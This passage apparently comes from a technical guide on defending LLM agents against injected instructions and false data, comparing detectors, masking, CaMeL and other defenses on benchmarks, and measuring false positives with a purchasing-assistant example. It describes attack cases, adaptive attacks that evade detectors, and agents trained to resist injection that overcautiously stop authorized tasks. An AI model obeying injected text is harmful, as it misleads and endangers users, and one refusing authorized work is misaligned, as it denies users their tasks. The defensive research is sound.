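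The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Choi and colleagues got three web agents, Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, to click page elements an attacker had chosen. The same attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which already used random identifiers. The researchers also found data injection flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

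### Data injection against whole agents

To compare defenses in a working agent, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to 96 tasks from AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. They also ran 935 of the benchmark's instruction injections, which succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defense and at most 0.7% with any of the defenses. The data injections succeeded more often.

| Defense | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
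|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scores content for signs of injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare the agent's actions with the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading any content | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes trusted names unpredictable | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted content away from the planning model | 25.0% |
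| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. The misses are unsurprising because Meta trained it to find instructions. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 data injections through and referred the other 14 to a person, but it gave the right reason for only one. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false data, so its actions looked fine.

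CaMeL's strict mode was the only complete defense, but it cut benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished, from 86.5% to 36.5%. A bug that dropped some of the labels showing where data came from may have worsened the normal mode's 23.1% result. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

Random field names need only a few lines of code and kept utility at 83.3%, slightly above Progent's 81.4%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, random names help the purchasing assistant's model find the genuine amount on one invoice, but if a buyer asks for the total of all payments to Norland this year, the model may include a false payment even though its field names have the wrong ending. It is better to calculate such totals with ordinary code from the original records. Random names also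 don't help with plain text, which has no field names to change.

### Masking parts of a page

All these data injections depend on the model receiving untrusted text next to trusted data. The placeholders in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* keep the two apart, but the agent can still ask limited questions about the hidden text. It names a placeholder, asks a question and chooses a type of answer, which can be a yes or no, a number, a date or one of up to 10 options. A second model reads the hidden text and replies, and the program passes on the reply only if it has the right type. For instance, the purchasing assistant could ask whether a review mentions paper jams, without receiving the review.

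The reply can't contain free text, so the guarantee against injected instructions holds even if the attacker completely controls the second model. But it holds only if the website's owner is honest, no flaw in the site lets a stranger's text escape from its region, and every untrusted element is labeled correctly.

Masking reduced utility only slightly. The researchers built 10 small websites, including a bank, a web shop and a job board, with 100 tasks in total, half of which required information from untrusted regions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Around 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the pages were less cluttered. On GitLab, a real service for software projects, the agents solved most of 41 kinds of task but failed on some that need free text, such as finding a contributor's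 name or email address. When a user could approve such text before the agent received it, utility returned to its level without masking, but safety then depends on the user's attention.

A separate test on GitLab used strengthened versions of published attacks against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defense, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately labeled one untrusted element as trusted, the success rate with masking rose to 6%. The margins of error were 5 to 8 points, so this is hard to distinguish from the 8% with a warning.

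The labels have to be correct, and someone has to write them. Covering GitLab, Reddit or Booking.com by hand took only 15 to 30 rules per site, and a site's owner knows best where strangers can post. For sites whose owners don't write rules, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them from a copy of the page with all the text removed, so that no injection could influence it. Their counts imply that the model missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. About a fifth of the kinds it masked on GitLab were trusted. These rules are accurate enough to reduce risk on an unlabeled site, but not to support a guarantee that requires every label to be correct.

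A masked region can also return a false answer of the right type, much like a false amount on an invoice. The researchers assumed an attacker with full control over the answers and looked for the worst outcomes on GitLab. Most were nuisances, such as the agent giving up on its task. In the two more serious cases, the agent could change the wrong project or give the wrong person access to one. In both cases, it asked about the candidates one by one and accepted the first "yes". The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating a second "yes" as a sign of tampering.

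## Choosing a model that detects injected instructions

A buyer who asks the purchasing assistant what Norland Paper wrote this morning needs the full email, and typed fields or masks would remove most of it. Fixed rules can check the email's characters and sender, but not what its sentences are meant to do, so developers often add a learned filter. The main kinds of learned filter need different inputs and training data, and some are much slower than others.

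| Kind of filter | What it receives | What its developers train it on | Cost for each tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard) | The tool output | Passages labeled as harmless or malicious | Hundredths of a second |
| Prompted judge | The tool output, often with the user's request | Nothing specific to injections | A second or more |
| Hidden test (DataSentinel) | The tool output and a secret key | Attacks from a simulated attacker | One call to a language model |
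| Activation probe (TaskTracker) | A model's internal numbers before and after it reads the tool output | Labeled passages run through the same model | One or two passes through a language model |
| Deleting filter | The tool output | Texts with the injected passage marked | From one short call per sentence to rewriting the whole text |

### Small text classifiers

Most downloadable detectors are small text classifiers. Their makers start with a language model already trained on general text, often one of Microsoft's DeBERTa models, which convert a passage into numbers that reflect its meaning but don't generate text. The makers then train the model further on thousands of labeled passages until its classifications mostly match the labels.

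Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a DeBERTa model as the base for each of Prompt Guard 2's two sizes, and describes a tokenizer that Meta modified to make oddly broken-up words less likely to fool the classifier. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes the training data for the first Prompt Guard, which included public collections of web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks, as well as injections that Meta generated and attacks from its own tests of earlier versions. It also states that the model is not immune to adaptive attacks.

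PIGuard's developers have published more about how they trained it. They combined 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless and 15,666 malicious samples, according to *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), whose title uses PIGuard's earlier name. Some formats were rare in this collection, so they had GPT-4o-mini write extra injections in 17 of them, including emails, tables and log files.

The first version of the classifier treated words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack wherever they appeared. Li and Liu found these words by giving the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a false alarm. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences with those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. It then correctly classified 87% of harmless but suspicious-sounding sentences,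 up from 64%, and detected 77% of attacks, up from 76%. Continuing to train the old version on the new sentences raised the first of these scores only to 68%.

A classifier's training data also limits where it works. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, found that safety classifiers designed for chat transfer poorly to text planted in an agent's environment. Liu found a similar pattern in a comparison of 15 injection detectors.

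### One email through a classifier

Suppose Norland Paper sends a long, genuine email with a delivery schedule, a price list and the sentence "Disregard our previous invoice, the correct one is attached." The numbers below are invented, except for the length limit, which comes from Meta's *Prompt Guard*.

1. The program cleans the email by fixed rules, and the classifier's tokenizer splits the result into 1,150 tokens.
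2. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so the program cuts the email into three segments: tokens 1 to 500, 451 to 950 and 901 to 1,150. The overlaps ensure that any sentence of up to 50 tokens appears whole in at least one segment.
3. The classifier processes the segments in parallel. For each, it returns two numbers, *b* for "benign" and *m* for "malicious", and the program converts them into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *e*ᵐ / (*e*ᵇ + *e*ᵐ).
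4. The first and third segments score 0.001 and 0.002. The second contains the sentence about the invoice. It gets *b* = 3.1 and *m* = 1.9, for a score of 0.23.
5. The program takes the highest of the three scores and compares it with the threshold, which the company has set at 0.5. The email passes, and the agent receives all of it.

With a threshold of 0.2, the program would have withheld the whole email, including the price list, because of one sentence. Clear cases tend to score near the ends of the scale. In Meta's examples, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blatant attack 1.000. The threshold matters for emails like Norland's that score in between.

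### Asking a general model

A general-purpose language model used as a judge needs no training data, and the developer can give it both the user's request and the tool output. It can then check whether the output is meant to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for, which a classifier that receives only the output can't do.

A yes-or-no answer leaves no threshold to adjust, so Liu used the probability that the judge's first word would be "Yes" rather than "No". If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 90%, the score is 0.06 / 0.96, or about 0.06. The wording of the question also matters, because a judge asked to find any instruction will flag "Please pay by Friday", while one asked to find only attempts to send money will miss an attempt to forward files.

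Judges are slow. Li and Liu measured 7.9 seconds per input for GPT-4o in 2024, compared with 0.015 seconds for their own classifier. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports about one second per item for detectors of this kind. At that speed, checking 300 supplier emails adds five minutes of computing a day, which users are unlikely to notice. The delay would matter more for an agent that opens 40 web pages one after another while a buyer waits.

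The judge is also a language model reading text that a stranger wrote, so an injection can mislead it as well as the agent.

### Training against a simulated attacker

DataSentinel uses this weakness to detect injected instructions. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the program asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the tool output that follows. If the model returns the key, the program treats the output as safe. If it doesn't, the program flags the output, because something in it has probably diverted the model from its task.

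For this to work, injections should divert the detector at least as easily as they divert the agent. DataSentinel's developers therefore fine-tuned the detector to be more sensitive to injections, while keeping false positives low. They used what mathematicians call a minimax objective:

min over *θ* of max over *a* of *L*(*θ*, *a*)

A simulated attacker looks for the text *a* that maximizes the detector's error *L*, training adjusts the detector's parameters *θ* to reduce that error, and the two steps repeat. In principle, the detector learns from the attacks it handles worst instead of from a fixed list.

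DataSentinel's developers reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some designed to evade it. Nasr and colleagues then tested it with a stronger attacker, and it caught none. The target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a detector. Training a detector against a simulated attacker prepares it only for attacks that the simulated attacker can find.

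MELON, another detector in the study, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If both runs lead to the same tool call, the tool output probably caused the call, so MELON flags it. The second run roughly doubles the computation. Attacks on a MELON-protected agent running Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

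### Reading a model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. TaskTracker uses them to detect when a tool output has changed the task that the model is working on. For the purchasing assistant, it would work like this:

1. The program runs a model on the buyer's request alone and records its activations, *h*₁.
2. It runs the model again on the request followed by Norland's email and records the activations, *h*₂.
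3. A small classifier multiplies each number in the difference *h*₂ − *h*₁ by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and flags the email if the sum exceeds a threshold.

A classifier this simple is called a linear probe. It adds almost no computation of its own, but it needs access to a model's activations, which companies that rent out closed models generally don't provide. The developer can use an open model for the probe and a closed one for the agent. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), TaskTracker read the activations of Microsoft's Phi models even when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. This requires an extra pass or two through the open model, and it works only if a text that diverts one model leaves a trace in the other.

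Two papers from October 2026 give reasons to be careful with published results for this type of detector. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* examines probes for agents that take many steps. Researchers had reported AUROC scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for these probes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen injected example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of a tool output within it, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using any activations. The harmless examples came from other moments of the same attacked runs, so a probe could score well by learning when injections usually arrive.

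*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* recommends adding two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same point in the same task without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an attack. Adding these also helps classifiers that read only text.

In the other paper, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested Attention Tracker, which measures how a model divides its attention between the user's request and the data. They found that it didn't generalize to AgentDojo, although its developers had claimed it would work on any dataset. Kawasaki and Lee replaced its single threshold with a trained classifier, which improved detection on several benchmarks, but AgentDojo remained difficult.

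### Deleting the suspect passage

A deleting filter removes only what looks like an attack and passes on the rest. In one version, a classifier scores each sentence and the program drops those that score above a threshold. In another, a language model returns the text without the suspicious parts, which takes longer because the model has to write out everything it keeps.

A false alarm then removes one sentence instead of a whole email, but that can still do harm. If the filter deletes "Disregard our previous invoice" from Norland's email, the assistant may pay both invoices, and nobody will know that anything is missing. The program should at least leave a visible note where it removes text. An injection spread over several ordinary-looking sentences is also likely to get through, because no single sentence scores high.

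When a language model does the deleting, the attacker's text may lead it to add or change words. Fixed code can prevent this by checking that the result contains only words from the original, in their original order. This check would still let the model change the meaning by deleting words, such as "not" from "do not pay".

A related filter has a model paraphrase untrusted content, in the hope that the rewording will disrupt any attack. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter and seven other defenses. Adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

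### Results under adaptive attack

Zhan and colleagues also measured how much adaptive attacks reduce detection. Protect AI's fine-tuned classifier flagged 61% of ordinary injections on each of two agents, but only 1% of adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. A prompted judge's detection rate fell from 34% on one agent and 72% on the other to zero on both. These figures are close to a worst case, because the agents ran on small models that are now very old and the attackers had full access to the agents and the detectors.

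Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses, some of them against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get harmful content from a model). Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Four of the defenses were filtering models. The table shows the results on AgentDojo for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the last column, GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard text included in the benchmark.

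| Detector | Benign utility | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that its false alarms made impossible, so they aren't fully comparable with the rest. PIGuard gave the most protection, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent finished. Prompt Guard had little effect on ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. Without any detector, changing the agent's model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Mini reduced successful adaptive attacks about as much as adding PIGuard to Gemini did, with almost no drop in ordinary tasks finished. Both models are now out of date, and a current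 one may resist attacks even better.

The detectors slowed the attacker a little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 attempts without a detector and 21 to 46 with one. People did even better than the automated attack. In a competition with over 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the automated attack had tried, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

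This attacker saw the detector's score after each of up to 800 attempts, an advantage most real attackers lack. Someone who emails the purchasing assistant gets no score, and hundreds of strange emails to one company would probably attract attention. However, anyone can download Prompt Guard or PIGuard and test a text privately before sending it. Keeping the choice of detector secret would make that harder, but a company shouldn't rely on secrecy.

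### Microsoft's email challenge

LLMail-Inject, a public contest run mainly by Microsoft researchers, came closer to real conditions. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorized message. They knew which defense they faced and learned how far each attempt got, but they couldn't read the assistant's replies. The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. A second phase that spring brought the totals to 839 participants, 461,640 submissions and 208,095 different prompts.

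Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the main phase succeeded completely. But most teams submitted many times, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many teams eventually succeeded. The first column of figures below covers the most demanding task, in which the assistant, running GPT-4o-mini, had to leak a number from another email. The second averages all tasks. The last two come from replaying attacks that had triggered the email tool, whether or not a detector had caught them.

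| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Detection rate, first phase | Detection rate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| TaskTracker, with Phi-3 | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| Prompted judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial text classifier, came last on every measure. This result is more convincing than a vendor's favorable figures because Microsoft's own researchers reported it. Meta, by contrast, tested Prompt Guard 2 on a private benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

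Abdelnabi and colleagues think text classifiers perform poorly because many of the attacks read like ordinary work email. They note that a basic classifier reduced attack success to 8% on AgentDojo, where the attacks follow simple templates. None of the three detectors flagged a harmless email in the replay, but those emails were synthetic, and real ones would probably cause some false positives.

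The judge had a detection rate of 99.4% but still let a third of the teams through, which repeated attempts can explain. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts would escape is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an email that escapes detection also has to work on the assistant. Still, a persistent attacker needs only one success, so a high detection rate offers much less protection against a determined person than against a single mass mailing.

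Attacks that escaped detection were also less effective. The assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the cases that a detector caught, but in only 4% of those it missed. An attacker who tones down an email enough to pass the filter often makes it too weak to influence the agent.

### More attacks can mean weaker training

Developers usually respond to successful attacks by collecting them and training on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the size of the collection can be misleading. The researchers used two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect injections that worked against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and then trained the model to resist each collection. Qwen3-4B was the agent's own model, not a detector.

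PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Yet the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of test cases, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

The larger collection led to the weaker agent in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but this is weak evidence that a larger collection makes an agent less safe. There were only 40 test cases, and in the main result, 19 were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one. In the other three combinations, the counts were 11 and 10, 8 and 6, and 5 and 6, in the same order. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, also points out that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks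 had already worked on them. The results do show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent.

He and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Once an attack program finds a technique that works, it tends to repeat it in new words, so a developer may end up training on thousands of versions of a few techniques. Their system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack program for finding new techniques. Agents trained this way were hijacked in at most 10% of the same 40 cases, even when attackers had about 250 attempts at each. The same problem could affect a detector's training data, so a company comparing detectors should ask how many techniques the data covers as well as how many examples it has.

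Training the agent itself to resist injections has a drawback that a separate detector avoids. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained this way sometimes stop before finishing a task that the user has authorized. In one example, the original model retrieved a verification code and completed a password change, while the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. The paper's own training method largely avoids this problem. For one model, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered benign utility by one point. However, the test used fixed attacks, and such results don't always hold in later tests. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, another model trained to resist injections, succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the attacks from LLMail-Inject worked on it.

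### Why use a detector at all

A company can install a detector without changing its agent. This matters most when the agent runs on a rented model that the company can't retrain. If the detector performs badly, the company can remove it the same day.

Detectors also stop some attackers who don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, but they still call detectors "a useful—but limited—component" of a broader defense because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The evidence varies by product. In the AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, while Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly affected it.

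Developers can also update a detector as new attacks appear. Microsoft updated Prompt Shields between the two phases of LLMail-Inject. The update modestly raised the detection rate, from 60% to 68% for first-phase attacks and from 43% to 49% for second-phase attacks. The organizers also added a blocklist of earlier attacks that covers close rewordings. For each sentence on the list, they generated paraphrases and used them to decide how similar a new sentence must be to count as a match.

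Finally, a flag warns the company of a possible attack. If an email from Norland's real address scores 0.98, someone may have broken into Norland's mailbox, and the company can call Norland and check other recent emails from that address. A fixed rule that deletes invisible characters gives no such warning unless the developer has it log the deletions. A detector gives no warning of attacks it can't recognize, such as the data injections that Prompt Guard 2 missed every time.

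For the purchasing assistant, a prompted judge that also receives the buyer's request looks like the best first candidate. It did best in the email challenge, and a one-second delay usually doesn't matter for supplier emails. The company should still compare it with a small classifier on the company's own emails, with both set to the same false positive rate. Whichever it chooses, it should expect a determined attacker to get through eventually.

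## Measuring false positives and what they cost

The company with the purchasing assistant needs to know how often its filter will stop ordinary work, whether it picks a prompted judge or a small classifier. Published false positive rates are little help because most come from collections of prompts, articles or web pages, while this filter will mostly screen order records, confirmations and emails. The company has to measure the rate on its own tool outputs.

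### Replaying harmless tool outputs

Liu used a cheap method for this in the October 2026 comparison of 15 detectors. Adapted to the purchasing assistant, it has five steps:

1. Collect ordinary tasks, along with the tool calls that complete them correctly.
2. Run those calls without the language model, and save each tool output exactly as the agent would receive it.
3. Run the detector on every saved output. Count the outputs it flags and the tasks with at least one flag.
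4. Choose a threshold at which the detector flags only a small share of these outputs, such as 1%.
5. Put test attacks into the fields that strangers can write to, run the same calls again, and count how many injected outputs the detector flags at that threshold.

Leaving out the model makes the test fast and repeatable. Liu knew the outputs in step 2 were harmless because the benchmarks' simulated tools contained no attacks until Liu added them. A company that takes its tasks from real logs can't be sure its outputs are harmless, so someone should read the flagged ones before counting them as false positives.

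Step 5 also needs care. Liu first labeled an output as injected if it contained the attack text word for word. But AgentDojo adds line breaks to long text, so this search missed every output that carried one of the attacks, and correct detections of those outputs would have counted as false alarms. Liu then switched to labeling an output as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean environment.

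The company should set the threshold on one group of harmless outputs and report the false positive rate on another. Liu used the same outputs for both, which favors the detectors. *PVDetector* (2026) set its 1% threshold on 100 harmless requests and tested on the rest. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 5% if one request is above the threshold.

A count of zero doesn't prove the rate is zero, either. *DefenseComposer* (2026) calculates that when something happens in none of 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to 8.8%. By the same formula, the company would need about 3,840 harmless outputs with no flags to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

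### Fifteen detectors and two judges

Liu replayed 97 AgentDojo tasks, which gave 339 harmless outputs, and 675 τ-bench tasks, which gave 1,533. The table shows eight of the 15 detectors and both judges. The first three columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Detection rate, AgentDojo | Detection rate, τ-bench | Detection rate, BIPIA |
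|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger size | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
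| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | Not reported | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5 7B | Not reported | Not reported | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

The false positive rates range from zero to over 90%, and the flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that said only "Password updated." Results on ordinary text did not predict these errors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs.

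A detector that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. The correlation between the two false-alarm rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Detection rankings were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. PIGuard, for example, ranked first for detection on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo.

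PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo also shows why the threshold matters. At its default threshold, PIGuard detected 73.1% of the same injections but flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in that test, so its detection rate alone would be misleading.

The two judges did worse than the best dedicated detectors, but a prompted judge did best in Microsoft's email contest. Liu's judges ran on small models from 2024 and used a single prompt, so a current model would probably do better. Still, the purchasing company should test a detector built for agents, such as Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, alongside a judge.

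Liu's figures also come from simulated tools, and real web pages and documents are messier. The attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, so the detection rates are upper bounds on how well the detectors would do against an adaptive attacker. The comparison did not include commercial services such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

Let *f* be the false positive rate and *n* the number of tool outputs in a task. If one flag stops the task and each flag is independent of the others, the chance of stopping a harmless task is

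1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

AgentDojo's tasks have 3.5 outputs on average. For ProtectAI v2, with *f* = 30.1%, the formula gives about 71%, close to the measured 69.1%.

The formula tends to overestimate the share of tasks stopped when the false positive rate is high. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would stop about 74% of tasks according to the formula, but it stopped 53.6%. Its flags were probably concentrated in certain tasks, and a task flagged several times is stopped only once. It is therefore better to count stopped tasks directly where possible and use the formula for planning.

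A detector with a 1% false positive rate stops about 3.5% of tasks with 3.5 outputs, but about 33% of tasks in which the agent opens 40 web pages. To stop at most one in 100 of those 40-page tasks, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.025%.

### What the training data explains

PIGuard does well on BIPIA because it was trained on similar inputs. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in the training data that PIGuard's developers published, complete with the surrounding emails, tables or code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test half appeared in PIGuard's data. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document. Removing the training half from the evaluation lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%.

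Training a detector on one half of a dataset and testing it on the other is standard practice, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on other kinds of input. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, though only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

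Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It led both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five relevant sources of its training data. Only these two detectors had published enough for an audit, and Liu searched only for exact copies. This is weak evidence for a general rule, but the company could reasonably ask any vendor whether the detector's training data resembled the company's own tool outputs.

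Even a detector with suitable training data can miss a whole type of attack. BIPIA includes injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, like the request for a haiku on a product page. PIGuard detected 93% of these, but no other method detected more than 39%. The Qwen judge detected only 1% of the injections that change how the model answers the user's own question. The question in Liu's prompt was about unrequested actions and tasks, so the judges might detect more of these attacks with a broader question, but probably with more false alarms.

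Formatting causes many of the false alarms. Liu stripped the markup from harmless README files, which are full of tables, badges and links, and PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs lowered the rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left detection almost unchanged. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu changed that label from "other" to "tool result", Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

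These improvements take little effort, but they don't make an unsuitable detector effective. With the field names removed and the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Researchers call it over-defense when a detector flags harmless text because it resembles an attack. NotInject, which Munirathinam also used, tests for this with harmless texts that contain trigger words such as "ignore". When Li and Liu introduced it in 2024, none of the existing open detectors they tested classified more than 60% of the texts correctly.

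More trigger words usually mean more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a general safety filter, flagged 1.8% of NotInject's texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other filters flagged none of the texts, but a filter that never flags anything would get the same result, so a NotInject score means little without a detection rate.

A good NotInject score also doesn't guarantee few false alarms on tool outputs. Despite its extra training on trigger words, PIGuard flagged nearly a third of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defenses learn several such shortcuts, reacting to a text's position in the input and its topic as well as to trigger words.

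In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how topic affects false positives, using 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all about subjects such as security, instructions or AI behavior. Their best classifier flagged 31% of these prompts, compared with 1.2% of the harmless texts in an ordinary test. Across five training runs, no threshold kept the false positive rate on these prompts at or below 10% while keeping the F1 score on the ordinary test, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, at 0.95 or higher.

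Training on more harmless examples that resembled attacks almost eliminated false alarms on similar texts that the researchers had written, but many false alarms remained on the prompts from public collections. A developer who writes both the extra training examples and the test could easily and wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

Shire and Kim chose these texts to be hard for detectors, so the rates don't predict how often a detector will flag everyday content. Few of Norland Paper's emails discuss AI security, so Shire and Kim's results on specialized subjects may matter more to a purchasing department. Two simpler classifiers flagged about 25% of passages from human rights court cases, compared with about 1% of texts about finance. The 25% is imprecise because one of the classifiers varied widely between training runs. Still, a company whose assistant reads supplier contracts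 should include some in its replay.

### How many flags are real

When attacks are rare, most flags can be false even if the detector is accurate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for intrusions. Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

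False positives matter because people stop responding to alarms. Axelsson cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would lose trust in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

For a detector in front of an agent, let *p* be the share of tool outputs that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of flags that are real is

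*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*p* is the hardest of these to find, and the most useful measurement comes from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes and found that about 1% contained text hidden from human readers and meant to influence the screening. In over 90% of those, the hidden text contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills. They call this data injection, though it needn't imitate any trusted data, and the practice began before companies screened resumes with language models. About 140 resumes, or roughly 0.07% of the total, contained hidden instructions.

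Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 web pages among 1.2 billion addresses in a public archive, or about 8 per million. The table applies these two rates, and a round 0.1% for comparison, to a million tool outputs. It assumes a detection rate of 82.2% (Horizon-Labs's result on AgentDojo) and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Rate of injections | Injected outputs | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | False positive rate needed for half to be real |
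|---|---|---|---|---|---|
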